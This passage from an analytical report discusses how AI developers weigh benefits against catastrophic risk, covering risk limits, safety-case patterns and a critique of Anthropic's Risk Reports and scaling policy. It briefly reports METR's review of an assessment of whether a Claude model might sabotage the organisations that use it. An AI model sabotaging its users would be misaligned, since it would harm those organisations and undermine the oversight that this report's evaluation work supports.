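If the four columns are equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe is about 28 times the original estimate. C then has an expected loss of $639 million, while E has an expected gain of $112 million. An analyst applying the expected-value rule should therefore use the average of the whole range. The middle of the range can be far too low, because the average depends mostly on the highest values.

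Another approach is robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They look for an option that does reasonably well in many possible futures. One way is to calculate each option's regret, the gap between its result and the best available result in the same future. C's largest regret is $4,250 million, in the last column. E's largest regret is $610 million, the lowest maximum among the five options.

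This method doesn't need a probability for each column, but someone still has to decide which columns to include. Leaving out the last column reduces C's largest regret to $40 million and makes C the best choice under this method. Ziosi and colleagues describe both robust decision-making and multi-criteria scoring as largely untested for frontier AI.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Human extinction is irreversible, unlike a $1 trillion loss to a country. Feakins and colleagues point out that in a risk assessment that multiplies probability by severity, the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Releasing a model that had any chance of causing one would then be infinitely bad. Withholding the model would be infinitely bad too if that left any chance of extinction from another cause, so the calculation could not rank the two options.

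If the analysts instead chose whichever option has the lowest chance of extinction and ignored everything else, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in that chance would justify any number of ordinary deaths, which few people would accept.

Large finite values lead to a similar difficulty. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them all has an expected cost of $800 billion, far more than any benefit in the example. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds something similar with a model of economic growth: a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if the planner gives heavy weight to the future. The decision then depends on whether the probability is, for example, one in a million or one in a billion, and no present method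 can measure that difference reliably.

Some catastrophes will also be missing from the calculation. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the harmful events that frontier AI might cause, and proposes a structured way to find more of them by inventing scenarios. An unrestricted release gives more people the chance to do something the analysts didn't foresee, so D's figures probably omit more than B's.

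Even a smaller harm deserves extra caution if nobody can undo it. HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and considers whether the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. A plain net-value calculation gives a lost dollar the same weight whether or not people can later replace what they lost.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

E's figures include the benefit of stronger safeguards, but not the value of anything else the developer might learn in six months, such as whether C is much more dangerous than it seemed. Over a single year, that knowledge cannot make up E's $320 million shortfall, because C's entire expected loss from catastrophe is $50 million.

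Waiting becomes more attractive if the developer could not reverse the release. If C's yearly risk continued for 20 years, the expected loss would be about $1 billion. A discovery that let the developer avoid a third of that loss could justify the delay.

If the developer can change the service after launch, it has a sixth option that isn't on the list, which is to release C now and add E's stronger safeguards after six months. Six months of C are worth $350 million and six months of E are worth $380 million, so the total is $730 million. That is better than either C or E alone, assuming the developer can finish the safeguards just as quickly with the model already on the market. The chance of catastrophe would be 3.5 in 100,000, which is still above the limit of 2 in 100,000.

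Waiting reduces danger only if someone uses the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. In the main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety knowledge. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, the risk would halve every 2.9 months and take about 17 months to fall to the ceiling.

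The company has 30 months in total, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the permitted 12. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the company could not keep both promises.

Gan also tests a policy of doing safety research first and then developing the model at the normal speed. With safety research about as weak as this policy can tolerate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for development at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not forecasts. But the model usefully separates the danger of training a more capable system from the danger of running the present one. The danger of running the present system continues every month, even while a pause stops the danger from training.

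### Limits proposed for frontier AI

Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. They argue that society has never settled its tolerance for AI risk. Companies have not stated theirs clearly either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Google DeepMind 4 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company never defined "severe harm" and had no acceptance criterion for misalignment.

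*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies define limits in terms of likelihood and harm, then use them to set capability thresholds. Companies would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can test for a capability more reliably than they can estimate a risk. Under this approach, people would consider benefits when setting a limit, but a developer would not consider them when applying it.

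In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to quantify this approach. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust for how widely the model is available. They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

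Under Anterola and colleagues' main assumptions, a developer of a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut dangerous users' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service would give them to keep the added expected harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of expected harm a year. Most of the inputs are illustrative values that the researchers chose themselves, and the $1 billion benchmark is a loose fit, since SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year of attacks. Their conclusion that public access would exceed $1 billion is more robust, because it holds even at the low end of their range for present cybercrime losses.

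For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any figure. They also don't intend their cyber calculation to decide whether a company should release a model. Their lowest proposed cyber threshold, which would trigger stronger safeguards, doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it if it reliably shows it can complete a full attack on a simulated 32-step network. Two models released in April 2026 had already completed such attacks.

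In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise adding a safety margin for uncertainty and accepting "good, not perfect" limits instead of waiting for better data. A margin can change the decision. If the developer in the example required its central estimate of the chance of catastrophe to be below a tenth of the limit, or 0.2 in 100,000, only option A would pass.

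AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that independent assessors could enforce a cap on the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster from each company, such as less than 1 per cent per month. The paper describes this as probably the best form of regulation, but one that needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out well.

A company that stayed at the cap of 1 per cent a month for a year would have an 11 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, more than 1,000 times HSE's limit on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public. That figure makes sense only in comparison with the alternative of developing at full speed, which in the AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. At the cap, the chance over the same period would be about 17 per cent.

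The LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* rejects this kind of tolerance. It lists limits from other fields, such as a US bridge standard that aims for roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a bridge's life, and argues that people should accept far less risk when everyone's life is at stake. But its argument rests partly on the claim that humanity faces no other threat from which only superintelligence could save it, so even this case for a strict limit depends on a comparison with the no-action option.

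### When a limit should come first

Assessors should apply a limit on risk before weighing benefits when the harm would be irreversible or would kill large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. Otherwise, a big enough benefit could justify almost any harm. A limit is also useful when the organisation doing the weighing stands to gain from release, because the organisation cannot meet the limit by raising its estimate of the benefits.

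A limit on risk can determine what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it has to hold the model back until it can show that the risk is low enough. The developer still has to estimate the risk, so a limit doesn't remove uncertainty.

People outside the company should help set the limit. Most participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, agreed that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. British regulators had a workable procedure for setting limits on dangerous substances in workplace air. According to HSE, a scientific group first looked for a level of exposure that posed minimal risk. If it could not set one, a second committee recommended a maximum based on what good practice could achieve, taking economic and social factors into account. The public could comment before the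 limit took effect. Benefits and costs therefore influenced the limit, but individual employers did not decide how much weight to give them.

A limit is arbitrary if nobody can explain why it isn't twice as high, or if the developer chose it after seeing which options would pass. One test is to work out how bad the limit implies the catastrophe would be. On the estimates in the example, E is better than C only if the catastrophe is at least as bad as losing $9 trillion. A developer that rejects C because of its limit should say so and give its reasons, for instance that $1 trillion leaves out deaths or lasting damage to trust in computer systems. Critics could then argue about the $9 trillion, which is easier to discuss than a probability of 2 in 100,000.

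A limit also cannot determine which option to choose when every option exceeds it. Suppose hospitals and power companies would face a 3 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic attack each year if the developer withheld the model, and a chance above 2 in 100,000 under every form of release. The developer could not reject every option, because withholding the model is one of them. It would have to compare the risks, and the limit would be useful mainly as a warning that someone needs to find a better option.

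## Writing benefits and alternatives into a safety case

A developer that has chosen an option has to show other people how it reached that choice. A table of net values gives them the result, but anyone who doubts it also needs to know which claims it depends on and what evidence supports each one. A safety case can set out these claims, arguments and evidence for benefits as well as harms. Researchers at the University of York have published two patterns, or reusable outlines, for such arguments.

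### An argument that a system is ethically acceptable

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the top claim that using an AI system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. By "ethically acceptable" they mean that none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Four claims adapted from medical ethics support the top one:

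- Benefit: the system benefits identified groups of people.
- Harm: it does not cause unjustified harm.
- Autonomy: it does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives, for example by manipulating them.
- Justice: the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is fair.

Their example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The developer lists everyone who might benefit, including passengers, pedestrians, residents and the city council. For each benefit, the developer has to show how likely it is, how much it matters to the group receiving it, and that someone will keep checking it after launch. The developer does similar work for risks and for limits on autonomy, producing three tables that show how each group fares.

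The argument deals with trade-offs in the justice claim. The developer has to remove unacceptable combinations of roles, such as pedestrians who bear a risk and get nothing in return, or human taxi drivers who lose their work without compensation. Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that the developer should not deploy the system if it cannot do this. The developer also has to check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being hard for disabled people to use.

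A group of specialists and affected people, or their representatives, then discusses what remains. They move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, general principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium". In the taxi example, the group might agree provided the council publishes air quality data and the drivers get retraining.

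Readers can inspect far more of this reasoning than they could with a single net value. But the richest participants could dominate the discussion, so Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation for vulnerable groups and an independent participant such as an ethicist. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of these benefits and harms, and that developers may have few baselines to compare them with.

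The pattern has no step for listing other options. This is a serious gap, because whether an objection is reasonable depends partly on what else the developer could do. A pedestrian might have to accept a small risk if every other way of moving people around the city were more dangerous, but not if a lower speed limit would remove the risk with few drawbacks.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) made the ethics pattern the top layer of a larger pattern. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument addresses safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, so that developers do not improve safety by unjustifiably sacrificing the others. An integrated argument links the ethical, social and technical parts so that readers can trace one to another. A grounded argument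 uses established safety engineering, such as identifying hazards in a particular setting.

The ethics layer sits above arguments about whole systems, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure. Those arguments sit above arguments about the AI models inside the systems, which take one form for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the layers with several small examples rather than a single running one. The example that best shows how the layers connect is about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden large change in the dose can harm the patient. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses and found it would have made such changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. They then changed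 the training to penalise sudden changes, which cut the model's figure to 8 per cent.

Retraining brought the rate of sudden changes much closer to the clinicians' rate, as Habli and colleagues say, but the model still made them almost three times as often. A hospital therefore could not claim that the model was no worse than present practice on this hazard. It would need either another safeguard or good evidence of a benefit that outweighed the difference.

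In another example, a satellite system that detects wildfires must raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month. This limit compares one type of error with one existing service. It does not show whether an alternative, such as more lookout towers, would protect people better.

The BIG argument requires a developer to argue that a system brings benefits and that those benefits are distributed fairly. It does not require a comparison with alternatives, so a developer could complete every part of it for one proposed system without considering delay, restricted access or a non-AI method.

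### People who bear risk without benefit

A plan whose total benefits outweigh its total harms can still be unfair to some of the people it affects. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. Only one repairman can stop it, and he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman is the better option by total harm, since it means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

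His broader objection is that when analysts add everyone's gains and losses together, a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because any resident could then stop a neighbour from driving, and people would constantly block one another's plans.

Hansson's own test begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only under certain conditions. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, quote the version from his 2013 book. In simpler words, it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if:

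- the risk is part of a social practice that persistently seeks justice and works to that person's advantage;
- the person accepts the practice in effect, by making use of its advantages;
- the person has as much influence over the risk as everyone in the same position could have without losing the benefits that justify it.

Hansson thinks driving is permissible on these grounds, because road transport benefits everyone. The condition about influence rules out a benevolent dictator who distributes risks fairly but consults nobody.

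The test is hard to apply. Rogers and colleagues tried it on three health practices, including breast cancer screening, which can detect cancers that would never have made the woman ill. They had trouble deciding where a practice begins and ends. Even so, the test drew their attention to morally important questions, and they concluded that at least some preventive practices are not justifiable.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) offers a more practical method. The analyst records who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Porter and colleagues took their rule about roles from this work. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists questions from a closely related method, such as whether the people exposed have all the relevant information and whether compensation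 could make the distribution less unfair.

A table of affected groups can answer most of these questions. The one below covers general release of the flaw-finding model, which enables 15 break-ins a year and prevents 40 in the earlier estimates. Like those estimates, the split between groups is invented.

| Group | Break-ins enabled | Break-ins prevented | Do they use the benefits? | Influence over the decision |
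|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of maintained software | 5 | 40 | Yes, by installing repairs | Some, if the developer consults maintainers |
| Users of abandoned software | 10 | 0 | No, nobody writes repairs for them | None |
| The developer | 0 | 0 | Yes, through revenue | Makes the decision |

There are 25 fewer break-ins overall, but users of abandoned software suffer 10 more, and general release fails all three of Hansson's conditions for them. If the developer merged the first two rows, readers would not see this. Someone outside the company should therefore check how the developer divided people into groups.

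The developer can also use the table to find remedies. Early access for maintainers enables only three break-ins in total, so users of abandoned software might suffer two more instead of ten. The developer could itself use the model to write repairs for abandoned software. It could also consult organisations that depend on that software, such as hospitals with old equipment, before setting the terms of access.

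If those users still bore some extra risk, Porter and colleagues' rule would require the developer to compensate them or not deploy the model. Withholding the model would leave other people to suffer the 35 break-ins that early access would prevent, so the developer has good reason to try hard to arrange compensation before giving up on the release.

### Claims to be no worse than present practice

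Recent templates for AI safety cases allow comparative claims. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include a "marginal safety claim", which states that a system is at least as safe as its previous version or another comparator. They reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often left out how well the comparator had been tested or how large a difference would matter.

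One of their templates is for tasks where nobody knows the right answers. The developer has to justify its choice of comparator, match the tasks and conditions, and decide how much worse the new system can acceptably be than the comparator. Its evidence can include agreement with experts, answers that stay stable when someone rewords a question, and people's attempts to make the system fail.

Lee and colleagues applied this template to a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8 per cent for a person and the model, compared with 3.0 per cent for two people. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5 per cent, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

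The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the new arrangement could be inconsistent about twice as often as the old one. Lee and colleagues also compared their limit with the 2.8 per cent rate, but to show that the new arrangement is "no worse" they needed a limit on the difference between the two rates.

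A larger problem is that consistent judgements can still be wrong. A person and a model that both favour polished writing could agree on the wrong supplier every time.

The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which was large enough to rule out a set increase in missed cancers, is a better example to follow. A developer making a "no worse than" claim should provide:

- the name and version of the comparator, with its own record of errors;
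- results for both on the same kinds of cases, in realistic conditions;
- an outcome that matters to people, or evidence that the substitute measure predicts it;
- the largest acceptable difference, fixed before the test, and a sample big enough to rule out anything larger;
- a plan for checking the claim once the system is in use.

For updates to an existing system, Lee and colleagues' template accepts a finding of no statistically significant decline in safety. This is a lower standard because a small test will usually miss a modest decline. Such declines can add up over several updates.

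Even a well-supported comparative claim covers only safety. Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types, none of which concerns benefits. A system that is at least as safe as present practice may not be more useful.

### A sketch for the flaw-finding model

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model decides on early access. The top claim in its safety case could be "Giving vetted maintainers access for the next year meets our safety limit and is better than the other options we considered." The table lists the supporting claims, again with invented figures.

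| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Criminals will use the model in no more than 20 serious break-ins a year | An estimate of 3, based on outsiders' attempts to get access and checks on the security of the weights | Unvetted people can get access easily enough to push the estimate above 20 |
| Safety | The developer can cut off a user within an hour of detecting misuse | Practice drills | A drill takes longer |
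| Benefit | Repairs will prevent about 35 break-ins a year | A forecast, then a trial in 400 software projects, half of them with access | After six months, projects with access have as many serious flaws as the others |
| Distribution | No group bears extra risk without a benefit or compensation | A table of affected groups and a programme to repair abandoned software | Someone identifies a group that the table omits and that is worse off |
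| Comparison | Early access does more good, on balance, than general release or withholding the model | Estimates for all three over the same period and against the same baseline | Early access prevents fewer than 28 break-ins, while the estimate for general release stays the same |
| Comparison | The developer considered every serious option | The full list, with reasons for dropping options | A reader proposes a workable option that would do better |

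The last column makes the argument much easier to challenge. A developer that decides in advance what would prove the argument wrong will find it harder to explain away a bad result. This also offers some protection against what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

When a claim is defeated, the developer may still have to decide what to do next. If early access prevented only 20 break-ins, its net effect would be 17 fewer a year, and general release would look better, with 25 fewer. But general release is worse for users of abandoned software, so the developer would have to reconsider how the benefits and harms are distributed before switching. If early access prevented fewer than three break-ins, withholding the model would be better than early access.

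### Why the safety branch should stand alone

Suppose the trial finds that maintainers with early access repaired no more flaws than those without it. The benefit claim then fails. The top claim also fails, because early access enables three break-ins a year and prevents none, so the developer should end early access. The safety claims still hold, because the model is no easier for criminals to reach than before, and the developer can rely on them while it withdraws access.

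It would be worse off if it had argued that the model was safe because it prevented 32 more break-ins than it enabled. The disappointing trial would then have invalidated the safety argument while maintainers were still using the model. A competitor could also invalidate that argument by releasing an equally good model, since the first one would then add little benefit. The safety branch should therefore count the break-ins that the model enables without subtracting those it prevents. This also helps protect the safety team's independence.

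Porter and colleagues' pattern partly mixes benefits into its claim about harm. The claim rules out only "unjustified" harm, and a risk may count as justified because the people who bear it also benefit. If the benefit disappears, the harm claim may fail even though the system is no more dangerous than before. This makes sense in an argument about whether a system is ethically acceptable overall, but readers cannot tell from the harm claim alone how dangerous the system is.

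A safety claim cannot be fully separated from the weighing of benefits, because any limit on risk already reflects a view of the benefits. If a model that meets the limit turns out to be useless, it still meets the limit, but whoever set the limit should reconsider it. The safety claim should therefore state only that the system meets a particular limit, and the comparison of benefits and alternatives should address whether the risk is worth taking.

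The developer also should not use the benefit branch to make up for a failed safety claim. If testers find that criminals could carry out 25 break-ins a year under early access, the developer could strengthen its access controls or choose another option. It could also openly ask whoever set the limit to raise it because repairs would prevent 35 break-ins, but until the limit is raised, it should report that the model has failed.

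## How AI developers weigh benefits in their published documents

Anthropic has gone further than other leading AI developers in publicly weighing benefits. Since February 2026, its safety policy has required it to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI's blog, found that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead.

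### Why Anthropic began weighing benefits

In an earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Because this limit was fixed, the company did not need to discuss benefits in its safety documents.

Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change:

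- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The RAND Corporation, for example, considers it currently impossible to protect a model's weights from a determined attack by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

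In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Because Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk below a limit, it needs another reason for going ahead, and its reason is the good it can do by remaining among the leading developers.

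Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund would prefer an open explanation, but they expect that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment would alarm people less than a pause would.

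The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

### What the policy requires

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some that only its staff use. After assessing each catastrophic risk and the overall level of risk, the company must explain whether it believes the corresponding benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Anthropic calls this the risk-benefit determination.

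The one-sentence requirement doesn't specify whose benefits count or how good the evidence must be, and Anthropic can meet it without considering any alternative.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule instead of with each release, so a determination may appear months after the decision it is supposed to justify. When the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but this needs to cover only the model's risks. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview explains why Anthropic restricted the model, but the policy did not require it to.

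Anthropic's policy requires it to reconsider, in each Risk Report, whether certain past decisions to use models inside the company still seem reasonable in light of new information. If Anthropic extended this review to public releases and recorded the benefits it expected from each, readers could compare its forecasts with the results.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic must cover four more topics if it finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead:

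- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier, including its contributions to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The item on benefits improves on the general determination because it lists keeping existing models separately from building more capable ones. A reader could support selling today's models and still oppose training stronger ones. Anthropic did one without the other in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model but kept selling the models it had.

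Relying on marginal risk can also change who approves the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve it.

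If a marginal-risk argument plays only a minor role, the developer must therefore address the four topics but does not need the extra approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, interprets the policy and so may decide whether the argument's role is major.

A larger gap is that Anthropic could find the absolute risk to be high and justify going ahead entirely by the medical research its models would speed up, without mentioning competitors. It would then not have to cover the four topics or get approval from the board and the trust. Accepting a high risk for the sake of benefits needs at least as much oversight as accepting it because competitors are doing the same. Anthropic could close the gap by requiring both approvals whenever it finds the risk to be high.

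### What outside reviewers examine

The policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic extent and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

Reviewers must address:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
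- how strong its reasoning is;
- whether they disagree with any key claims;
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further.

Reviewers must also judge whether Anthropic's redactions reasonably balance its own interests against the public's interest in transparency. None of these items mentions benefits. A reviewer could treat the risk-benefit determination as a key claim and disagree with it, but nothing in the policy prompts them to. Anthropic also chooses reviewers for their experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, which is little help in judging whether a claim about medical research is realistic.

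METR's reviews in 2026 were also about risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a separate document on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. METR saw an unredacted version and thought that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on AI automating research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show whether it was below the level of concern. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version of the report.

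METR did not review the benefits, but its criticism affects the risk-benefit determination because that determination starts from the premise that the risks are low. If the evidence for that premise is weak, Anthropic needs larger or better-supported benefits to reach the same conclusion.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the benefits of the company's being at the frontier in about four of its more than 100 pages, and states its cost-benefit determination in two sentences. Anthropic believes that the risks are low, with a caveat about speeding up AI development, and that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things.

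The benefits fall into three groups, and Anthropic gives examples of each:

| Claimed benefit | Examples in the report | What readers would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting especially useful applications | Discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for non-profits; more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in 28 days | What the users achieved, and what they would have used instead |
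| Making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy | Published methods for filtering dangerous requests and testing models' behaviour | Which companies adopted them, and how much risk fell |
| Informing the public and governments | Research on AI's economic effects; support for California's SB 53, which passed | Whether anyone decided differently because of Anthropic |

The numbers in the report measure prices and usage, not outcomes such as a treatment reaching patients sooner. Anthropic does not estimate the total benefit or compare it with an estimate of harm.

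Anthropic chose a sensible baseline for measuring benefits. It says it focuses on what it adds beyond the industry as a whole, so it does not claim credit for everything AI might do. This may make its discussion of benefits too modest. The discussion includes little about what ordinary customers gain from the models, which could be the largest benefit.

Almost all the benefits in the section come from the company as a whole rather than from a particular model. Anthropic could keep advising legislators and publishing safety research if it withdrew Opus 4.6. According to the policy's introduction, however, Anthropic aims for the benefits of its *models* to exceed their costs. Because Anthropic credits the whole company's work to its decision to continue, readers cannot tell whether any one model was worth releasing.

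Anthropic defends this in the section by arguing that these activities depend on having models among the best in the world. It argues that it can find out whether a safety practice is commercially viable only by using it while competing, and that lawmakers take it more seriously because it builds such models. Both claims are plausible, but they show only that being near the frontier has value. Anthropic could be near the frontier while releasing its models three months later or training fewer of them.

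The only alternative Anthropic considers is ceasing to be a frontier company. It says there are many other ways to do good but does not assess any of them. In November, Amodei rejected the all-or-nothing question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. A determination that followed his advice would compare several ways of continuing.

### The harm from speeding up AI

In the February report, Anthropic qualifies its case by acknowledging that its models may help other developers build powerful systems sooner, possibly without equivalent safeguards. Competitors can train models on the outputs of Anthropic's models or work out its methods. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the industry and encourages the production of more computer chips.

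Anthropic says it is not obvious whether faster progress makes the world safer or more dangerous. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian countries. It might also bring very advanced AI before computing power becomes even more plentiful, which could make later progress less sudden.

Many companies would have left this harm out, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it. But the harm is closely tied to the benefits, because staying at the frontier both gives Anthropic its influence and pushes competitors to go faster. If nobody knows whether the acceleration does more harm than good, nobody knows whether staying at the frontier does more good than harm overall, unless the benefits are large enough to outweigh the worst plausible effect, and Anthropic does not argue that they are.

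It could have made the uncertainty easier to judge by stating what would change its conclusion, for example that the determination would fail if its releases brought dangerous capabilities forward by more than a certain number of months. Researchers could then have tried to estimate the number.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In February, Anthropic wrote that if risks rose, the benefits section might carry more weight and go into more detail. At the time, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as "very low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August edition, reports that Anthropic had raised both ratings to "low" and was less confident than before about the one for automated research.

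Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues about risk in much more detail than most safety documents do. The chapter on misalignment is about 60 pages long, excluding its appendix. Anthropic divides the argument into eight main claims, lists ways the argument could be wrong, and includes a critique by its own model, Claude.

The benefits, by contrast, are mostly a list of good conduct. According to Mowshowitz, they include:

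- the restricted release of Mythos Preview;
- refusing to allow certain uses of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons;
- supporting several state laws on AI safety;
- robust safeguards, and research on alignment and the welfare of AI systems;
- publishing information about its models and their risks;
- work on job losses and on especially beneficial uses of AI.

Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

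Some of these items may be counted twice. Anthropic rates each risk after taking its safeguards into account. If it also counts a safeguard as a benefit, that safeguard both lowers the estimated harm and is weighed against the harm that remains. A safeguard is an extra benefit only if it also makes other companies' models safer, for instance because they copy it. The February report made that argument explicitly.

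Readers can also compare the claim about robust safeguards with the rest of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one eleven-month failure that Anthropic disclosed. Mowshowitz explains that about 50,000 people working for a contractor used models without the bioweapon filters because the system had labelled their conversations as internal. A fair account of the benefit would mention this failure, though it does not make the safeguards worthless.

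The report also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release. Because the public cannot use it, its benefits to society are indirect. For example, it might help Anthropic do safety research, but it might also help the company build its successor sooner. A determination for Model 2 should therefore differ greatly from one for a public model. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping, but a public model and an internal one are not similar in how they benefit society.

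### A number Anthropic could have used

Anthropic has published some risk estimates that could be a starting point for a rough comparison with benefits. As Mowshowitz recounts, the August report estimates that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The report also says that an attack with a new kind of biological weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. It gives 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the chance of such an attack and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

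Suppose, cautiously, that the 1 per cent chance corresponds to an expected cost of $100 billion a year. An event ten times as damaging, with a 0.2 per cent chance each year, would have an expected cost of $200 billion a year. If Anthropic's models raised that chance from 0.2 to 0.202 per cent, they would add $2 billion a year to the expected cost. If the lowest estimate also refers to a decade, the added cost would fall to $5 million.

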